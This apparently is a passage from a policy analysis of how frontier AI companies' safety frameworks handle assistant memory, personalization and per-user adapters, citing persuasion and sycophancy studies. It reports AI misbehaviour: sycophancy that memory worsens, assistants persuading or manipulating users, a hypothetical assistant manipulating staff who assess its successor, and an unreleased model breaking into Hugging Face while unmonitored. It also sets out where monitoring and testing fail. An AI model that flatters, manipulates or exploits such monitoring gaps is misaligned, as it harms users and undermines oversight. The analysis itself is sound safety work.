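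METR had extensive access to non-public data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But the review considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If they had, some of the warning time that the argument depends on was already gone, even before allowing for memory. METR's conclusion about the overall risk is still reassuring, because a model can cross an early warning threshold without being close to causing a catastrophe.

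Astra would have needed a relative gain of about 14 percent to reach the provisional score for Critical on the closest of its four main biology tests. For a rough comparison, *ReasoningBank* reports relative gains of 6 to 20 percent from memory.

This comparison is only about size, because fixing software and answering biology questions are very different tasks. Astra was also much further from the Critical scores on the other three tests, and OpenAI bases its decision on all the evidence, so one higher score would not necessarily have changed the result. But a gain as large as researchers have measured elsewhere would not be small compared with the margin, and testing Astra with a well-filled memory could have shown whether a similar gain occurred here.

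Once a model has reached the highest threshold in an area, as Astra has in cybersecurity, the size of the margin matters less than whether the model's safeguards still work when the assistant remembers earlier sessions.

### What monitoring would catch

Monitoring has one clear advantage over testing because it examines the system people actually use, including its notes. If someone uses an assistant to plan an attack, a good monitor may detect the plan whether the assistant's skill comes from its weights or from six months of notes, so the company does not need to know exactly how capable the assistant has become.

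This works for obvious misuse but less well for a gradual gain in ability. The network manager might ask in July for the same kind of help she asked for in February and get much better answers. Her requests wouldn't look suspicious. If an attacker practiced on harmless tasks first, those sessions would look ordinary too, and the monitor would have to catch the later ones.

Memory can also shorten the time available to respond to an attack. When OpenAI relies on usage monitoring as a safeguard, it may claim that it can stop malicious users before they achieve "an unacceptable scale of harm". If good notes let an assistant complete an attack in one day instead of ten days of trial and error, a review team that needs two days to investigate an alert would no longer be fast enough, even if the monitor were just as accurate.

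OpenAI promises to monitor changes in elicitation techniques and best practices, and to reassess its evaluations as needed. This could include responding to published research such as *ReasoningBank*. But the promise concerns techniques across the field, so OpenAI could keep it without examining how its own customers' assistants change over time.

A company also has to decide which systems to monitor. OpenAI's newer monitoring was not running on the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since sensibly widened this monitoring, which from 7 August covered all of Astra's work with tools. But if a company uses its capability tests to decide where monitoring is necessary, it can't also count on monitoring to catch the cases those tests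 missed.

Google DeepMind's framework has a similar weakness. Its detailed process for developing and testing safeguards applies to models that have reached a threshold. If a model's notes took it over a threshold after release, it would at first have only the safeguards Google DeepMind had chosen for other reasons.

Anthropic has the most ambitious plans for monitoring its own staff's use of AI. At its automated research threshold, it intends to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems analyze them, a state it calls "eyes on everything". These logs could show that internal agents were getting faster as their skill libraries grew, but they would not cover customers' assistants.

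A company could use aggregate figures, without reading anyone's notes, to compare how often its assistant completes long tasks in customer accounts with large memories and in new accounts. People who have used an assistant for six months also write better requests, so the company could ask some volunteers to switch memory off for a few weeks to separate the two effects. If memory made a large difference, the company would have good reason to run the dangerous-capability tests again with a full memory, even if it had not changed the model.

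## Personalization to individual users

A stored profile of a user's preferences is a small memory, so the frameworks' triggers apply to it in much the same way as to other saved notes. Personalization also raises the question of whether the frameworks track the harms it is most likely to affect. Knowing what a user believes, worries about and likes to hear is of little use for designing a weapon, but it could make an assistant better at persuading or flattering that user. A company that has no test for manipulation will miss this problem even if it reassesses the model at the right time.

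### Which documents cover manipulation

| Company | Voluntary framework | Separate document for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Exploratory critical level | None |
| OpenAI | Dropped persuasion in April 2025 | Defines harmful manipulation but sets no risk tiers for it |
| Anthropic | No threshold for manipulating the public | Lists harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses |

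Of the three frameworks, only Google DeepMind's has a threshold for a model's influence on people's beliefs and behavior. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", and if severe harm could reasonably result. The wording fits personalization because it allows for influence that builds up over many conversations.

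However, Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and has not added a lower, tracked level, though it has for CBRN weapons. It also classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines in terms of "threat actors". If an assistant gradually talked its own user into something harmful because its training had rewarded agreement, there would be no threat actor. Google DeepMind argues against very burdensome security for manipulative models because the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse.

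When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it said the risks did not fit its criteria, but did not specify which criteria they failed. It argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations and its support for state laws on labeling the origin of content. The framework now covers persuasion only in a research category on long-range autonomy, which includes social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) when an attack requires it.

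In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the framework's other three risks, but not for this one. It considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

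Monitoring after release is a reasonable way to address influence operations, which depend on networks of accounts and audiences that no test before release can reproduce. It can also examine real user profiles. But an assistant that influences only its own user leaves no network of accounts to find, and monitoring starts after people have been exposed.

Anthropic wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The policy addresses manipulation only indirectly. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, Anthropic recommends that developers provide evidence that their models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. Anthropic also says it studies risks to election integrity,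 which the policy's thresholds don't cover.

### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

Current models are persuasive even without personalization. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

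*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, AI increased charity donations, compared with a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

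None of these experiments compared an AI that had a profile of the participant with one that did not. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of information it gave. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

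The researchers suggest several explanations, with different implications for personalization. Each claim may add a little persuasion, in which case a profile of the listener might not help much. Or making more claims may raise the chance that the listener hears the argument that suits them best. If so, an assistant with six months of notes might be able to choose that argument at the start. The data do not show which explanation is right.

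Direct tests of personalization have produced conflicting results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts findings from two teams. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found only small effects in much larger experiments, with 76,977 participants and 19 models.

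A third result falls in between. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans in 64.4 percent of the debates in which the two were not equally persuasive. Without them, it had no statistically significant advantage over humans.

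These experiments mostly used short exchanges and profiles with few personal details. Hackenburg's persuaders and participants were strangers to each other, whereas the network manager's assistant can draw on six months of her conversations. The evidence therefore suggests that knowing a few personal facts makes persuasion modestly more effective at most, but it provides little information about the effect of a detailed history.

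It also leaves open whether influence builds up with repeated use. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers suggest that the practical consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

### Personal information and sycophancy

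There is more direct evidence that personal context makes models more agreeable. When OpenAI investigated the GPT-4o update, it had already seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain et al., 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people to test how models answered with and without that context. With it, models were generally more likely to give overly affirmative answers. Memory profiles produced the largest increases (+45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the abstract). Models also reflected a user's point of view more, but only when they could infer it accurately from the context.

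The finding points to a gap in the definitions of manipulation, though it comes from a small sample of 38 people and overly agreeable answers are often harmless. Google DeepMind's threshold covers *changing* beliefs and behavior, but a sycophantic assistant may instead make users more certain of a mistaken belief they already hold. OpenAI's definition requires "strategic" distortion, which fits a propaganda campaign better than a habit of agreeing.

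### How well the companies' reasons hold up

The later experiments strengthen thezvi's objection to OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion. They make it difficult to argue that persuasion fails OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable, at least for short conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also cast doubt on some of the defenses the companies rely on. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. The researchers also cite earlier evidence that labeling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive, which weakens the case for relying on labels to address the problem.

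The companies have a better argument about severity. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) concludes that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in the world at large. Linch also thinks that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. This supports the companies' description of the field as immature and could justify an exploratory threshold like Google DeepMind's. It is a weaker reason for having no threshold at all, since a company that doesn't test regularly will have trouble noticing when AI starts to out-persuade professionals outside the lab.

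### When the risk rises for one user

An average can hide a large change for a few people. Suppose a million people use the example company's assistant, and it endorses a user's false belief in 2 percent of the conversations where one comes up. The company then adds personalization. The rate rises to 30 percent for 10,000 users and falls slightly, to 1.72 percent, for everyone else:

average = 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 1.72% ≈ 2%

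A test that reported only the average would show no change, although 10,000 people now get such answers 15 times as often. If the company tested 200 random accounts, it would have a 13 percent chance of missing every affected user. If only one person in the million were affected, random testing would be almost useless. The company would do better to simulate users whose histories are most likely to cause trouble.

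All million users have the same weights, W₂, so they all have the same model under Google DeepMind's definition. OpenAI also hasn't made a new deployment when one user's profile grows. Whether the system has reached a threshold is a separate question that depends on whether the user is a danger to others or the person at risk.

Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks concern what a system can do for a capable attacker, not for the average customer. If one user's profile and notes enabled the assistant to carry out attacks at OpenAI's High level, the system would have reached that level on a literal reading of the framework, even if other users noticed no difference. One attacker can be enough to cause severe harm, but the company might never find out that the system had reached that level.

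The frameworks offer much less protection when the user is the one at risk. An assistant that encouraged one person's delusions could severely harm that person without coming near any company's threshold. The main exception is a user with unusual power, because changing that person's mind could affect millions of people. Google DeepMind's "high stakes contexts" could include an official deciding whether to go to war, and Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems could apply if an assistant manipulated the staff who judge whether its successor is safe.

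### A separate set of weights for each user

Now suppose the company replaces the text profiles with a small adapter for each user, trained on that user's conversations. User i gets answers from:

Wᵢ = W₂ + Aᵢ

If a company retrained a separate model for each of 10 million users every week, it would produce 520 million versions a year. There would no longer be one set of weights that everybody uses.

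Google DeepMind would still count every W₂ + Aᵢ as the same model. But each adapter comes from its own training run, arguably a post-training run, and each W₂ + Aᵢ looks like a new version. On a strict reading, the company would have to decide 10 million times a week whether a version needed another full assessment. Google DeepMind says it runs its lighter check on "various checkpoints", so it could presumably test a sample.

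OpenAI's case would be simpler for a model below its High thresholds, because the exemption covers models that "we" fine-tune and here OpenAI, not the customer, does the training. Models already at High fall outside the exemption. For them, launching the service could count as a significant change in deployment conditions, much like enabling fine-tuning, but the later adapters might receive no separate attention.

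If the adapters counted as publicly deployed models, Anthropic would have to cover them in its next Risk Report. The only practical way to do so would be to analyze them as a group, which would require evidence that they were similar. Anthropic could not safely assume this, because narrow training can change a model's behavior broadly.

Random testing can provide some of that evidence. If a fraction p of adapters is dangerous and the company tests n of them, the chance of finding no dangerous ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a useful approximation:

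largest plausible p ≈ 3 / n

If the company tested 3,000 adapters and found nothing wrong, up to 0.1 percent of its users' adapters, or 10,000, could still be dangerous. To lower that limit to 100, it would have to test about 300,000 adapters.

The company could reduce the problem by limiting how far an adapter can move the weights and by training test adapters on extreme conversations before launch. If monitoring raised a concern about one user, the company could switch that user back to plain W₂. Text profiles are still easier to check than adapters, because staff or software can read a profile and delete a troubling line, while the numbers in an adapter have no obvious meaning.

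### Harm spread across many people

Personalization could also cause a great deal of harm through many separate incidents. If a hypothetical service had 500 million users, and its personalized assistant contributed to a grave injury for one user in 100,000 each year, there would be 5,000 grave injuries a year, each in a different place and under different circumstances.

The total is in the range of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which mentions the death or grave injury of "thousands of people" and does not require a single event. But OpenAI also requires a tracked risk to be "instantaneous or irremediable", and it could argue that these injuries accumulate slowly and that it could stop them by switching off the feature.

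California's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude these harms more clearly, because the harm must come from a single incident and no incident here injures more than one person. OpenAI's own governance framework is slightly more flexible, because it includes risks from a single incident as only one example of severe harm.

Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm adds up across people, so 5,000 separate injuries could count as much as one disaster that injured 5,000. However, Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale", and the injuries would still have to result from manipulation in a high-stakes context. Under Anthropic's policy, 5,000 scattered injuries would hardly amount to destabilizing global systems, but a gradual shift in the political views of hundreds of millions of people might.

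It makes sense to keep these definitions narrow, because a catastrophe framework that had to cover every widespread harm would become a general product safety policy, and the specialists who test for biological weapons would have less time for that work. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. But with such narrow definitions, the frameworks' reassessment rules have little bearing on the harms that personalization seems most likely to cause.

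Harms this thinly spread are also hard to detect. Suppose personalization doubled the rate of some injury from one to two in 100,000 users a year. A company would need to follow about 2.4 million users with personalization and 2.4 million without it for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A company with 500 million users could run that comparison, but outside researchers could not without the company's help.
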